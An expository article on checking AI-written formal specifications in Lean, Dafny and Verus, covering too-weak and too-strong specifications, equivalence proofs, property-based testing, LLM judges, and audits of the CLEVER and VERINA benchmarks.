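# Checking AI-written formal specifications with agentic judges and property-based tests when equivalence cannot be proved

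## What makes a formal specification right or wrong

Formal verification is the practice of proving, with a computer checking each step, that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. That description is the formal specification: a statement in a logical language of which inputs the program must handle and which outputs are correct for them. It usually comes in two parts. The precondition P(x) picks out the valid inputs x. The postcondition Q(x, y) is the relation that an input x and its output y must satisfy. A program f is correct relative to the specification when

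for every x: if P(x), then Q(x, f(x)).

A verifier is software that checks a proof of this statement. Researchers often pair language models with the verifiers Lean, Dafny and Verus. Lean relies mainly on explicit proofs, while Dafny and Verus (which is for the programming language Rust) rely mainly on automatic solvers.

Experts long wrote both specifications and proofs by hand, which took so much work that formal verification was limited to a few highly valued systems. Language models now write much of both. Their unreliability does little harm in proofs because, as Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction*, a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so a model that makes up a step has to try again. Specifications have no such filter. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain that a checked proof establishes that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms.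 The checker can't determine whether the formal model matches the real code or whether the specification matches what anyone wanted, so it accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement.

This matters more now that proofs have become easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a joint project with Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The specifications came from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which uses small test programs to run libraries on generated inputs. Anthropic restated the expected outcome of those tests as a property of the compiled program, which must exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety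 error or failed assertion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers those entry points in a modelled machine and does not rule out other bugs. A library could return wrong answers and still satisfy this specification, provided no assertion in the test program caught them.

This is a reason to be exact about what the proofs establish, not a criticism of them. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop saying "formally verified software" and name the verified properties instead. A post quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) gives an example, a program with a Lean correctness proof. Its application code produced no memory errors in 105 million test executions, but the testing still found two bugs, both outside what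 the proofs covered.

### Too weak and too strong

Finding the largest entry of a non-empty list of integers is a small enough task to show every way of going wrong. Call the list xs and the result r. The right specification is:

Precondition: xs is not empty.
Postcondition: r is in xs, and x ≤ r for every x in xs.

For [3,1,2], the only result that passes is 3. Without the membership clause, the specification would also accept 7, because 7 is at least as large as every entry. The specification would then be too weak, meaning that it accepts some wrong behaviour. A program that adds up the absolute values of the entries would satisfy it on every list, and a verifier would certify that program.

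A specification is too strong if it rejects some correct behaviour. Suppose a function should return the largest entry of a list, and the specification requires the result r to be in the list and to exceed every other entry. This works for [3,1,2], but for [3,3] it rejects the correct answer, 3, because neither 3 exceeds the other. A specification can also both reject correct behaviour and accept incorrect behaviour. For example, "r is the first entry" rejects 2 for [1,2] and accepts 1.

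People tend to notice when a specification is too strong because the proof for a correct program fails, although they may lose days looking for a bug in the program. A specification that is too weak is harder to notice because the verifier can accept an incorrect program. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give a Dafny version of the maximum task in which the postcondition accepts any non-negative result, so a method that returns 0 for [5,3,7] passes the verifier.

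Measurements by Vempaty and colleagues suggest that missing or loose postconditions are common in practice. They reran an earlier code-generation pipeline with the model Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, taking ten samples per problem. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples. Of those accepted, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a predicate or function from the specification file. The researchers note that a meaningful postcondition can be written inline without naming anything defined elsewhere, so a missing reference does not show that the postcondition is empty. The pipeline's prompt may explain the 94.7%, because it contained a worked example with tests in place of a postcondition. Still, Dafny's acceptance of the samples without a postcondition does not show that their outputs are right, because nothing in the proof concerned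 the outputs in general.

One pipeline forces every certificate to refer to the specification. Of its fully verified Rust programs, 11.48% on one benchmark and 14.82% on another failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could have caused these failures, but so could errors in translation between languages or in the tests. The totals do not show how many failures came from each cause.

One extreme fault is vacuity, where a statement is true only because its conditions can never be met. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from the FaithformBench paper, in which researchers gave a model a deliberately false step to formalise: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The correct value is 45.) The model restricted x to the natural numbers, but no natural number x satisfies 3^x = 5. Any conclusion follows from an impossible hypothesis, so the theorem has a valid proof, but that proof is no evidence that the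 original step is correct.

Adding a requirement to the postcondition makes a specification stronger, but adding one to the precondition makes it weaker, because the program then has to be correct on fewer inputs. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verifiable code in Lean, contains a case where the task allows a number k up to and including the count of distinct entries in a list, but a model wrote a precondition requiring k to be strictly less than that count. A program could return a wrong result when k equals the count and still verify. When the fault is in the precondition, it is clearest to say that the precondition excludes valid inputs or admits invalid ones.

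### Matching a specification to an intention

All of this assumes that someone knows what the program should do. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title phrase for the general problem of turning what a user means, usually expressed in a few sentences of ordinary language, into specifications that a machine can check. The paper's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For [1,2,3,2,4], this could mean keeping one copy of each entry, which gives [1,2,3,4], or deleting every entry that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. A formal postcondition specifies one of these behaviors, but it cannot show that the user wanted that one.

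Lahiri concludes that a specification has no oracle except the user. In testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a result is right. Tests and proofs can check a program, but both presuppose a specification or a substitute for one. The practical question is then which substitutes are good enough, and the article discusses two.

Examples of correct input and output can help show whether a specification is too strong or too weak. It is too strong if it rejects a correct example. To test whether it is too weak, testers alter the correct outputs and count how many of the altered ones it rejects. The results are only as good as the examples and the alterations, and the alterations should resemble mistakes that people and models really make.

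The other approach gives the user something easier to judge than a formula. TiCoder, a system developed by Lahiri and others, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and shows the user an output to mark as right or wrong. If the user wants the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might show the inputs [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] with the output [2,2]. Rejecting that output establishes that the user wants a set. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The effect is large, but the study was small and used benchmark problems. TiCoder also can't reveal a misreading that every candidate program shares, because their outputs won't differ.

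"Too strong" and "too weak" are clearer terms for a specification's faults than "unsound" and "incomplete", whose meanings can swap depending on the convention. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" when it does not reject valid implementations and "complete" when it rejects incorrect ones, so "unsound" means too strong and "incomplete" means too weak. Logicians ordinarily call a system sound when everything it accepts is true, and applying that convention to postconditions reverses the two words. *VERINA* calls the precondition with the strict inequality "unsound", although it lets wrong programs through.

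### Equivalence, and why a proof of it is often unavailable

If a trusted specification already exists, the strictest way to grade a new one is to prove that the two are equivalent. Specifications (P₁, Q₁) and (P₂, Q₂) are equivalent when

for every x: P₁(x) ⇔ P₂(x), and
for every x with P₁(x), and every y: Q₁(x, y) ⇔ Q₂(x, y).

An equivalence check is a machine-checked proof of both lines for a generated specification and a reference specification. The reference is usually written by people, and a benchmark treats it as the right answer. The CLEVER benchmark scores models this way and calls the result an isomorphism proof. The second line contains two implications. If Q₁ is the generated postcondition and Q₂ is the reference postcondition, proving Q₁ ⇒ Q₂ shows that Q₁ is not too weak, and proving Q₂ ⇒ Q₁ shows that it is not too strong.

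Equivalent specifications can look quite different. Another postcondition for the maximum requires r to be the least upper bound of the list, with no explicit membership condition: r is at least every entry, and r ≤ u for every number u that is at least every entry. The original postcondition implies this one because r is in the list, so any u that is at least every entry is at least r. For the converse, let m be the largest entry, which exists because the list is finite and non-empty. Since m is at least every entry, r ≤ m; since r is at least every entry, r ≥ m. So r = m, and r is in the list. The converse depends on the precondition that the list is non-empty. Over the natural numbers, r = 0 satisfies the least-upper-bound postcondition for the empty list, but no r satisfies the original because the list has no members.

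That proof takes four lines. For real specifications there are several separate reasons why an equivalence check may not be on offer.

Most software has no reference specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as conflicts between a program's behaviour and the implicit rules for how it should work. While a rule remains implicit, there is no formula to compare the generated specification with in an equivalence proof. Asking for a reference is also somewhat circular, because anyone who has a trusted one hardly needs the generated specification, except to grade the model that wrote it.

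The reference specification may be wrong. Lahiri discusses a Dafny specification for the common elements of two arrays, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and forbade repeats, so the empty list satisfied it for any two arrays. Replacing "implies" with "if and only if" fixed this by also requiring every common element to appear in the result. Automated checks on the same collection found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the human labelling had missed. When a faulty specification serves as the reference, an equivalence check accepts specifications that reproduce the fault and rejects correct ones.

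The informal text may allow several readings, as with the duplicates, so two specifications can both be faithful to the same sentence without being equivalent. An equivalence check between them then correctly fails, but the failure is not evidence that either specification is wrong.

No algorithm can decide whether two specifications are equivalent for every possible pair, although many particular pairs are easy. To see why, take any polynomial p in several variables with integer coefficients, and a program that takes a list x of integer values for those variables and returns a result r. The postcondition "r = 0" is equivalent to "r = 0 and p(x) ≠ 0" exactly when p has no integer root. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970, completing work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial.

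The proof may also take too much work. The Anthropic project took 180 million lines, about 1.5 million per library, for a property far simpler than full correctness. This complicates grading, because when a model gives up on finding an equivalence proof, the failure alone does not show whether the specifications differ or the search was too weak.

### Looking for a counterexample at random

Disagreement is much easier to establish than agreement because it requires only one counterexample, a concrete input (or input and output) on which a claimed property fails. Property-based testing looks for a counterexample by generating many random inputs and checking the property on each.

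*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) turned this into a practical tool for Haskell. The programmer writes a property as an ordinary function that returns true or false, and QuickCheck runs it on 100 random inputs by default. In one of the paper's examples, the property is that reversing two joined lists gives the reversed second list followed by the reversed first. This property passes, but if the programmer swaps the order by mistake, the first test fails on the lists [2] and [-2,1]. Programmers have since rebuilt QuickCheck for around 40 languages. Lean's version is the Plausible library. Before attempting a proof, a user can run Plausible to draw values for the variables in the statement, evaluate the statement on them and print any counterexample. This works only for statements that Lean can evaluate on concrete values, which excludes many that quantify over infinitely many objects.

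How much does a clean run tell us? Suppose that a fraction p of the samples would expose the fault, and that the draws are independent. One sample misses with probability 1 − p, so n samples find the fault with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault shows up once in a thousand draws (p = 0.001), 100 samples find it about 10% of the time and 2,000 samples find it about 86% of the time. Excluding such a fault at the usual 95% confidence level takes roughly 3,000 samples with no failures.

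However, p depends on both the fault and the generator, and nobody knows it beforehand. Suppose a tester compares the too strong specification of the maximum with the correct one by drawing lists of two integers from −20 to 20, the range in Claessen and Hughes's simplest integer generator, and a proposed result r from the same range. The specifications disagree only when both entries and r are equal, which happens on average once in 1,681 draws, so a hundred samples find the fault about 6% of the time. If the tester instead computes r with a correct program, only the two entries have to be equal, so p rises to 1 in 41 and a hundred samples find the fault about 92% of the time. If the generator never repeats an entry within a list, p is 0 and no number of samples will find the fault.

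Preconditions can skew random tests toward small inputs. QuickCheck discards inputs that fail the precondition and draws again, up to 1,000 candidates by default. When Claessen and Hughes tested the insertion of a number into an ordered list, 49 of the 100 passing tests used the empty list and 32 used a list with one entry. Longer random lists are seldom in order, so most of them had been discarded. Claessen and Hughes solved this by writing a generator that produces ordered lists directly. The errors they found were split roughly evenly among generators, specifications and programs, so a failed test was about as likely to expose a bad specification as a bad program. Researchers have since used random tests to check specifications themselves, as in the LeetProof system.

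### Language models as judges

Random testing can compare a formula with another formula or a program, but not with a paragraph of English. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the specification and the informal description and judges whether they match, which the verifier does not check. It needs no reference specification or proof, but it can pass a faulty specification (false acceptance) or fail a good one (false rejection).

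An agentic judge is an LLM judge that can also run tools, such as the proof checker, and revise its verdict based on the results. In the earlier example, the specification requires the result to exceed every other entry. A judge that only reads might well accept this as a match for "return the largest entry". A judge with access to Lean can try [3,3] and prove that no result satisfies the specification. Lean cannot settle whether [3,3] ought to have an answer, because that depends on the English description, though few people would dispute that it should once they saw the case. A rejection from an agentic judge can therefore come with a counterexample that anyone can inspect. An acceptance often means only that the judge looked for a counterexample and found none, so the strength of that evidence depends on which cases it tried.

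## Scoring by proof of equivalence: the CLEVER benchmark

In the CLEVER benchmark, a model earns credit for a specification only by proving in Lean that it is equivalent to a reference specification. The grading uses no judge or random tests. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) built *CLEVER* from HumanEval, adapting 161 of its 164 problems. Two of the remaining three depend on Python's dynamic typing, and the third requires an MD5 checksum, for which the team found no Lean library. People wrote all the reference specifications, spending about 25 minutes on each and another 15 minutes reviewing each other's work.

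### Two proofs per problem

Given an English description, a model writes a specification without seeing the reference specification, and then has to prove the two equivalent. It then writes a program in Lean and proves that the program satisfies the reference. A problem counts as solved only when Lean accepts both proofs. The second proof uses the reference rather than the model's own specification because Thakur and colleagues wanted to measure programming separately from formalisation. A mistake in the reference therefore affects both halves of the score.

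A CLEVER specification is a single condition on a program f and an input x, with any precondition built into it. Problem 53, which asks for the sum of two integers, is the simplest case. The reference requires f(x, y) − x − y = 0, a roundabout wording meant to keep the answer out of sight. One model wrote f(x, y) = x + y. The equivalence theorem for this pair is

for every f: (for all x, y: f(x, y) − x − y = 0) ⇔ (for all x, y: f(x, y) = x + y).

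Rearranging the equation proves both directions. The earlier definition of equivalence compares two specifications input by input, but CLEVER's theorem compares the programs that satisfy them on every input, which leaves a loophole.

### The case for proofs, and against copied answers

One of Thakur and colleagues' two complaints about earlier benchmarks was that they relied on tests, which cover only some inputs. CLEVER runs HumanEval's example cases on each generated program, but the team left the results out of its measure of success. In *CLEVER*, a forum post announcing the benchmark, Thakur (2025) stressed that Lean's type checker does all the verification.

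The other complaint was that models could get credit for trivial programs. FVAPPS, an earlier collection of Lean problems with automatically generated specifications, has a problem about the least money needed to win every vote in an election, where some voters will join for free once enough others have. A program that always returns 0 satisfies all the problem's theorems, which require only that the answer is not negative, does not exceed the sum of all the prices, and is 0 in a few special cases.

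Even a specification of the right strength can give the answer away. Problem 72 asks whether a list q is a palindrome whose sum is at most w. If the specification is "the result is true exactly when q is a palindrome and its sum is at most w", its second half is already a program. GPT-4o copied it and needed only a few lines of simplification to prove the copy correct. Thakur and colleagues therefore wrote CLEVER's references as non-computable statements, meaning statements that Lean cannot evaluate by computation alone. For problem 72 they replaced the definition with four implications:

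```
r → q is a palindrome
r → the sum of q is at most w
q is not a palindrome → not r
the sum of q is more than w → not r
```

GPT-4o now wrote its own palindrome test, by reversing the list, and its proof failed. Thakur and colleagues present this as evidence that the model could no longer succeed by copying.

But all four lines hold when r is false, so a program that always returns false satisfies this reference, just as the program that always returns 0 satisfied the election theorems. The last two lines only restate the first two in reverse, and nothing requires the result to be true for a palindrome with a small sum. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited the benchmark and reported the fault in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, titled *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* in its latest version. Non-computability may have made such faults harder to notice, since a specification that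 Lean cannot run is harder to test on examples.

### The results in 2025

Thakur and colleagues tested six set-ups with a limit of 600 seconds per problem. Four were language models working from one or two examples: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. The other two combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 with COPRA, an agent that searches for Lean proofs step by step. GPT-4o with COPRA did best on specifications, proving 3 of 161 equivalent to the reference. Claude 3.7 with COPRA did best on programs, proving 14 correct. No set-up completed both proofs on more than one problem, and the only problem on which any did so was the sum of two integers.

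These scores did not distinguish wrong specifications from correct ones whose equivalence proofs the models failed to find. Between 71% and 87% of the generated specifications compiled, so the models could usually write valid Lean. Failed proof searches plausibly accounted for some of the failures, because equivalence proofs can be long. The proofs that Thakur and colleagues wrote by hand for a few practice problems outside HumanEval ran from 29 to 82 lines, while those the models found ran from 16 to 45.

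By 2026 proof search was no longer much of an obstacle. Sosso and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on the benchmark as agents that could run Lean, read its error messages and try again. In 805 attempts at proofs of both kinds, Claude failed or ran out of time only 27 times.

### Valid specifications that the benchmark rejects

When the agent did not prove equivalence, it had to report that the failure was its own, that at least one of the specifications was wrong, or that both were reasonable but different readings of the English. The last two verdicts required a counterexample or a rigorous argument. Sosso and colleagues reviewed Claude's verdicts by hand, and the CLEVER team accepted those about the benchmark.

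Claude produced a specification judged valid for 159 of the 161 problems, but a specification with a proof of equivalence for only 67. Neither of the other agents passed the equivalence test on more problems. Of the 92 problems that make up Claude's difference, 79 had a flawed reference. In the other 13, the reference was a defensible reading of the problem that none of Claude's valid specifications shared. None of the 92 resulted from failing to find a proof that existed.

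Lean checked a proof for each of the 67 problems, while the total of 159 depends on judgement. Both totals count a problem if any of up to three runs succeeded. Changing the 159 by a few problems would not change the overall conclusion, because the flawed references can be checked one at a time and most of the faults are obvious once pointed out.

CLEVER's method did much better on the 80 problems with no fault found in the reference or its helper functions. Claude matched 65 of them, or 81%.

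The same gap appears in whole solutions. Claude solved 59 problems by CLEVER's own standard, which requires both proofs to be made against the reference. In 2025, older models with less time solved 1. Claude solved 151 if a solution can instead be a valid specification and a program proved correct against it. Claude proved 104 programs correct against the references, but 34 of these proofs used a flawed reference, so those 34 do not show that the program matches the description.

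### What was wrong with the references

Of the 80 flawed references, 48 contain a slip in how the author expressed an idea in Lean. The most common slip, in 15 references, confuses a condition on the input with a requirement on the output. Suppose that a function should return the remainder of n divided by p, and that p must be positive. In simplified form, the author meant the first of these lines and wrote the second:

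```
0 < p → r = n % p      -- intended
0 < p ∧ r = n % p      -- written
```

In the first line, "0 < p" is a guard. When p is 0, the input is invalid and the implication holds for any r, so the program may return anything. In the second line, "0 < p" is a conjunct, so the specification is false when p is 0, whatever r is. No program can therefore satisfy it on every input. Problem 49 has this fault.

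The opposite confusion also occurs. Problem 24 asks for the largest divisor of n that is smaller than n. With r for the result, the reference on the dataset page, Hugging Face's *CLEVER*, comes to this:

```
0 < n → 0 < r → r ∣ n → (∀ x, x ∣ n → x ≠ n → x ≤ r)
```

Here r should be a positive divisor of n, but the arrows turn both requirements into guards. A program that always returns 0 fails the guard "0 < r", so the rest of the formula never applies and the program satisfies the reference.

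Missing parentheses account for 12 more. In Lean, ∧ binds more tightly than →, and → more tightly than ↔. The reference for the length of a string, problem 23, has the following form, where f is the program, s the string and r = f(s):

```
r = 0 ↔ isEmpty s ∧ (0 < r → r - 1 = f (drop 1 s))
```

The author meant to require separately that r is 0 exactly when the string is empty and that dropping one character lowers the length by one. That needs parentheses around "r = 0 ↔ isEmpty s", because without them Lean parses everything to the right of ↔ as one side. As a result, a program that returns 5 for every string satisfies the reference for string length. On a non-empty string, "r = 0" and "isEmpty s" are both false, so the two sides agree and the condition holds. On the empty string, "r = 0" is still false, and the right-hand side is false too, because dropping a character from the empty string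 leaves it empty and 5 − 1 is not 5, so the condition holds again.

Claude sorted all the faults into twelve types for the audit. Five references have two faults each, so the counts add up to 85.

| Fault | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guard and requirement confused | 15 | Problem 49: no result is correct when the modulus is 0 |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | Problem 23: string length may be 5 for every string |
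| Condition that also covers invalid inputs | 7 | Problem 67: malformed input needs a result that cannot exist |
| Natural-number arithmetic | 4 | Problem 153: a negative score becomes 0, because subtraction stops there |
| Reading past the end of a list or string | 4 | Problem 64: the empty string yields a default "A", which counts as a vowel |
| Mixed number types | 3 | Problem 100: a list must have negative length when n is negative |
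| "Or" clause that lets too much through | 3 | Problem 12: the longest string need not be the longest |
| Existence claim that is too easy to meet | 2 | Problem 34: the sorted distinct entries of any list may be the empty list |
| Wrong meaning | 21 | Problem 89: the cipher decrypts instead of encrypting |
| Missing requirement | 8 | Problem 20: the closest pair of numbers ignores repeated numbers |
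| Missing edge case | 4 | Problem 5: putting 4 between the entries of [1] may give [1,4] |
| Extra requirement | 2 | Problem 71: the tolerance is too tight for an answer rounded to two decimals |

The first eight rows list mistakes in Lean, and the last four list mistakes about the task itself. Other researchers had already found some of the defects by random testing.

Nearly all of Claude's faulty specifications were of the second kind, most often with a requirement missing. Claude made 10 such errors in a run with a minimal prompt and 2 in a run with guidelines and example cases. A check for missing parentheses would have found many errors in the references but very few in Claude's specifications, which is a reason not to design checks for model-written specifications around the mistakes that people make.

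Three generated specifications passed the equivalence check only because they repeated the reference's fault. Kimi K2.5's specification for problem 20 failed to account for repeated numbers, as did the reference, and GPT-5.4 reproduced the reference's faults in problems 95 and 97. For problem 95, GPT-5.4 proved equivalence when it had only the English description. In a later run, it was also given HumanEval's test cases, which exposed the fault that the proof had missed.

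### Second readings

In 13 problems neither specification was wrong. Problem 30 is to return the positive numbers in a list. The reference on Hugging Face fixes which numbers appear and how often, but not their order, so it accepts [2,3,5] for the input [5,3,−5,2]. Claude's specification requires the original order. Problem 21 is to rescale a list so that the smallest number becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. This is impossible if all the numbers are equal, and the specifications differ on how to handle that case. A programmer might want either version, and the English description fits both.

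The disagreements are mostly about the details of a task. Claude classified their causes across all the runs, sometimes giving several for one problem. Of its 142 classifications, 73 concern which inputs are valid or how to handle special cases such as an empty list, 37 concern conditions on the output such as order, and only 10 concern the meaning of the task.

Problem 32, one of the thirteen, asks for a root of a polynomial of odd degree. The reference accepts an approximate root, where the polynomial's value is within a millionth of zero. The description never mentions approximation, and every specification that Claude wrote required an exact root. But the benchmark also requires the program to return a rational number, and the only real root of x³ + 2 is irrational, so no program can satisfy the exact version. Still, a model writing a specification from the description has no obvious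 reason to choose the approximate version.

Sosso and colleagues tried to close the gap by helping Claude guess the reference authors' choices. They first gave it the test cases and guidelines drawn from patterns in the references, but the gap remained. They then took 105 problems that were still unmatched and asked Claude for every reading that a reasonable person could defend, and no others. Claude wrote 290 candidates, and 15 of them, covering 11 problems, were proved equivalent to the reference. At least two of those 15 proofs were of the empty kind described below.

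So few matched for two reasons. First, most of the 105 problems had a flawed reference, which a correct specification cannot match. Second, where the reference was sound, each independent choice the description left open multiplied the number of possible readings. If a description leaves open whether order matters, what to do with an empty list and whether to restrict the output on invalid inputs, it has eight readings, but Claude wrote fewer than three candidates per problem on average. Asking for more readings also brought back errors that the guidelines had removed, because Claude began to defend less likely readings.

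I expect even a complete list of readings to be a poor basis for scoring, because a match on the fifth try shows only that the reference was among the model's guesses.

It is better to settle the intended meaning of each description before scoring, as Sosso and colleagues recommend. The benchmark's developers could write more precise descriptions or fix details such as the types in advance, or an LLM judge could look for and resolve remaining ambiguities until only one reading is left.

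### Equivalence between impossible specifications

The loophole in CLEVER's theorem comes from its general form. For specifications P and Q, the theorem is

for all f: (for all x: P(f, x)) ⇔ (for all x: Q(f, x)).

Let x range over the natural numbers, including 0, and take these two specifications:

P(f, x): x is positive and f(x) = 2x.
Q(f, x): x is positive and f(x) = 3x.

One requires doubling and the other tripling, and both include the guard as a conjunct. At x = 0, "x is positive" is false, so P(f, 0) and Q(f, 0) are false for every program f. That one input makes both "for all x: P(f, x)" and "for all x: Q(f, x)" false for every f, regardless of what the specifications require at other inputs. The theorem states that, for each f, the first of these statements holds exactly when the second does. Since neither ever holds, the theorem is vacuously true and has a valid proof, so CLEVER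 would count doubling and tripling as equivalent.

An unsatisfiable reference therefore accepts a specification exactly when no program can satisfy it. A model that answered "False" to every problem would match all the unsatisfiable references. In the audit, this loophole accounts for only two of Claude's 67 accepted problems. One is problem 67, from the table. The other is problem 160, which asks for the value of an arithmetic expression and uses a benchmark helper function that returns nothing on division by zero.

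Sosso and colleagues propose two repairs. One is to state the theorem input by input:

for all f and all x: P(f, x) ⇔ Q(f, x).

The impossible input no longer hides the others. Let f(x) = 2x and x = 1. P(f, 1) is true because 1 is positive and f(1) = 2, but Q(f, 1) is false because it requires f(1) = 3. This is a counterexample, so the theorem is false and nobody can prove it.

The other repair keeps CLEVER's theorem but also requires a witness, a program with a proof that it satisfies the specification on every input. Every program fails at 0 under both P and Q, so neither has a witness, and the pair is rejected before the equivalence proof. If the author corrects the guards, f(x) = 2x becomes a witness for P. It does not satisfy the corrected Q, so the theorem correctly fails.

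When each specification restricts only the output at the given input, a witness f that satisfies both specifications everywhere is enough for the theorem to imply that they agree at every input. Suppose that at some input x, one specification accepted an output y that the other rejected. Changing f only at x, so that it returns y there, would give a program that satisfies the first specification on every input but fails the second at x, which contradicts the theorem.

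Each repair has a drawback. The input-by-input theorem can be false for equivalent specifications when one of them refers to the program's results on other inputs, as the reference for string length does. With its parentheses restored, that reference accepts exactly the programs that return the length of every string, so it is equivalent to "f(s) is the length of s". But for a program with f("ab") = 2 and f("b") = 7, the direct version holds at the input "ab", while the recursive one fails because it requires 2 − 1 = 7. This makes the input-by-input theorem false. The witness avoids this problem but requires a further correctness proof, and for two of CLEVER's problems that proof would have to settle an open conjecture. Problem 39 asks for the nth prime Fibonacci number, and nobody knows whether there are infinitely many. Problem 123 depends on the Collatz conjecture in a similar way.

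The input-by-input theorem also does not detect a fault that the witness does. If Q required f(x) = x + x instead of 3x, it would agree with P at every input, including the impossible one, so the theorem would be true even though no program satisfies either specification.

Neither repair helps when the reference is wrong but satisfiable. The string-length reference with its missing parentheses has a witness, because it is satisfied both by a program that returns the true length and by one that always returns 5. Under either form of the theorem, a correct specification still fails to match this reference, and a specification with the same parentheses missing still passes. The repairs also don't help when a specification follows a second reading of the problem.

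## Proof first, tests second: the VERINA evaluator

CLEVER gives no credit for a specification without a proof of equivalence. The evaluator in *VERINA*, the Lean benchmark with the overly strict precondition mentioned earlier, also tries to prove equivalence first, but runs tests when the attempt fails.

The benchmark has 189 programming tasks. Its developers translated 49 from a Dafny collection by hand, corrected a model's translations of 59 more, and took the other 81 from students' work in a course on theorem proving. Each task has an English description, a program, a reference specification and a set of tests.

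A positive test is a valid input with its correct output. A negative test is either an invalid input or a valid input with a wrong output, and a label records which. The median task has 5 positive and 12 negative tests. The developers made the negative tests by altering each positive test in at least three ways, or in one way if the output can only be true or false. They confirmed that every reference specification agrees with all its tests.

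One task is to remove the entry at position k from an array s, counting positions from 0. The reference precondition is k < s.size. The postcondition has three clauses: the result is one entry shorter than s, the entries before position k are unchanged, and the later entries move one place left. For s = [1,2,3,4,5] and k = 2, the correct output is [1,2,4,5]. The negative tests include the outputs [1,2,4], [2,2,4,5] and [1,2,4,4], each of which breaks exactly one clause. A generated postcondition that lacks one of the clauses will therefore accept one of these wrong outputs.

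### Four relations and four verdicts

Let P and Q be the reference precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ the generated ones. The evaluator checks four claims, each for all x and y:

| Claim | What is wrong if it fails | Tests that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| P(x) ⇒ P′(x) | P′ excludes valid inputs | Valid inputs |
| P′(x) ⇒ P(x) | P′ admits invalid inputs | Invalid inputs |
| P(x) and Q′(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y) | Q′ is too weak | Wrong outputs |
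| P(x) and Q(x, y) ⇒ Q′(x, y) | Q′ is too strong | Correct outputs |

Together the four claims amount to equivalence, input by input. CLEVER's loophole, where one impossible input makes two unrelated specifications equivalent, does not arise.

A good postcondition can hide a useless precondition, so it is important to check the precondition separately. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a specification whose postcondition accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one in its tests, but whose precondition accepted none of the required inputs. The example was written by hand, so it does not show how often models make this mistake.

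The evaluator handles each claim as follows:

1. A language model tries to prove the claim in Lean for all inputs.
2. If that fails, the evaluator substitutes the values from the tests. The reference formulas now drop out, because the labels already record what they would give. The first claim, for example, becomes "P′(x) is true" for each valid x in the tests.
3. Lean evaluates the resulting statement outright if it can.
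4. If it can't, usually because variables remain inside the statement, Plausible tries up to 1,000 random values for them.
5. The evaluator repeats the procedure on the negated claim and keeps whichever answer is definite.

The last step helps with statements that something exists. Suppose that, after substitution, a postcondition still requires some number z with a certain property. The negated statement is that every z lacks the property, so a single z that has it is a counterexample. Random values of z that lack the property don't refute the original statement, because another value could have it.

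The verdict is "holds" if there is a proof, "does not hold" if there is a counterexample, and "might hold" if the claim passes the tests without a proof. It is "unknown" if neither Lean nor Plausible can test the claim. For example, o4-mini's postcondition for the length of the longest increasing subsequence included a condition on every possible list of integers, and the verdict was "unknown".

Unknown verdicts turn a model's score into a range. The lower end counts every unknown as a failure, and the upper end counts them all as passes. VERINA's charts show this range as an error bar, but it does not measure sampling error.

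### Wrong by one in each direction

For the array task, suppose one model writes the precondition k < s.size − 1 and another writes k < s.size + 1. The tests include the valid input s = [1,2,3,4,5] with k = 4, which removes the last entry. The first precondition excludes this input because 4 < 4 is false. The tests also include k = 5 for the same array, which is invalid because the last position is 4. The second precondition admits this input because 5 < 6 is true. Lean settles both cases by arithmetic, with no proof search or random values.

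This works only because the tests include the boundary. On a five-entry array, k = 4 is the only valid position that exposes the first fault, and k = 5 is the only invalid one that exposes the second. In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 0.65 invalid test inputs per VERINA task, so at least a third of the tasks have none. Some of those tasks allow every input, so they have no invalid inputs to test. In the rest, the tests cannot catch a precondition that admits too much.

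### What the verdicts rest on

In 2025 the proof stage contributed very little. The *VERINA* developers used o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 as provers on specifications the same two models had written. The provers proved all four claims for 1.6% to 3.7% of the specifications, depending on the pairing of writer and prover. In the testing stage, 51.0% of o4-mini's specifications and 41.6% of Claude's passed.

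Every specification with a full proof also passed the tests. The developers then inspected 20 randomly chosen specifications that had passed the tests but had no proof, and found all 20 correct. This is encouraging, but with a sample of only 20, the false acceptance rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

They also varied the number of random values that Plausible tries, using o4-mini's specifications and five random seeds:

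| Random values | Passed with the help of random values | Counterexample found | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 5.6% | 21.3% | 7.3% |
| 1,000 | 5.7% | 21.3% | 7.2% |
| 2,000 | 5.7% | 21.3% | 7.2% |

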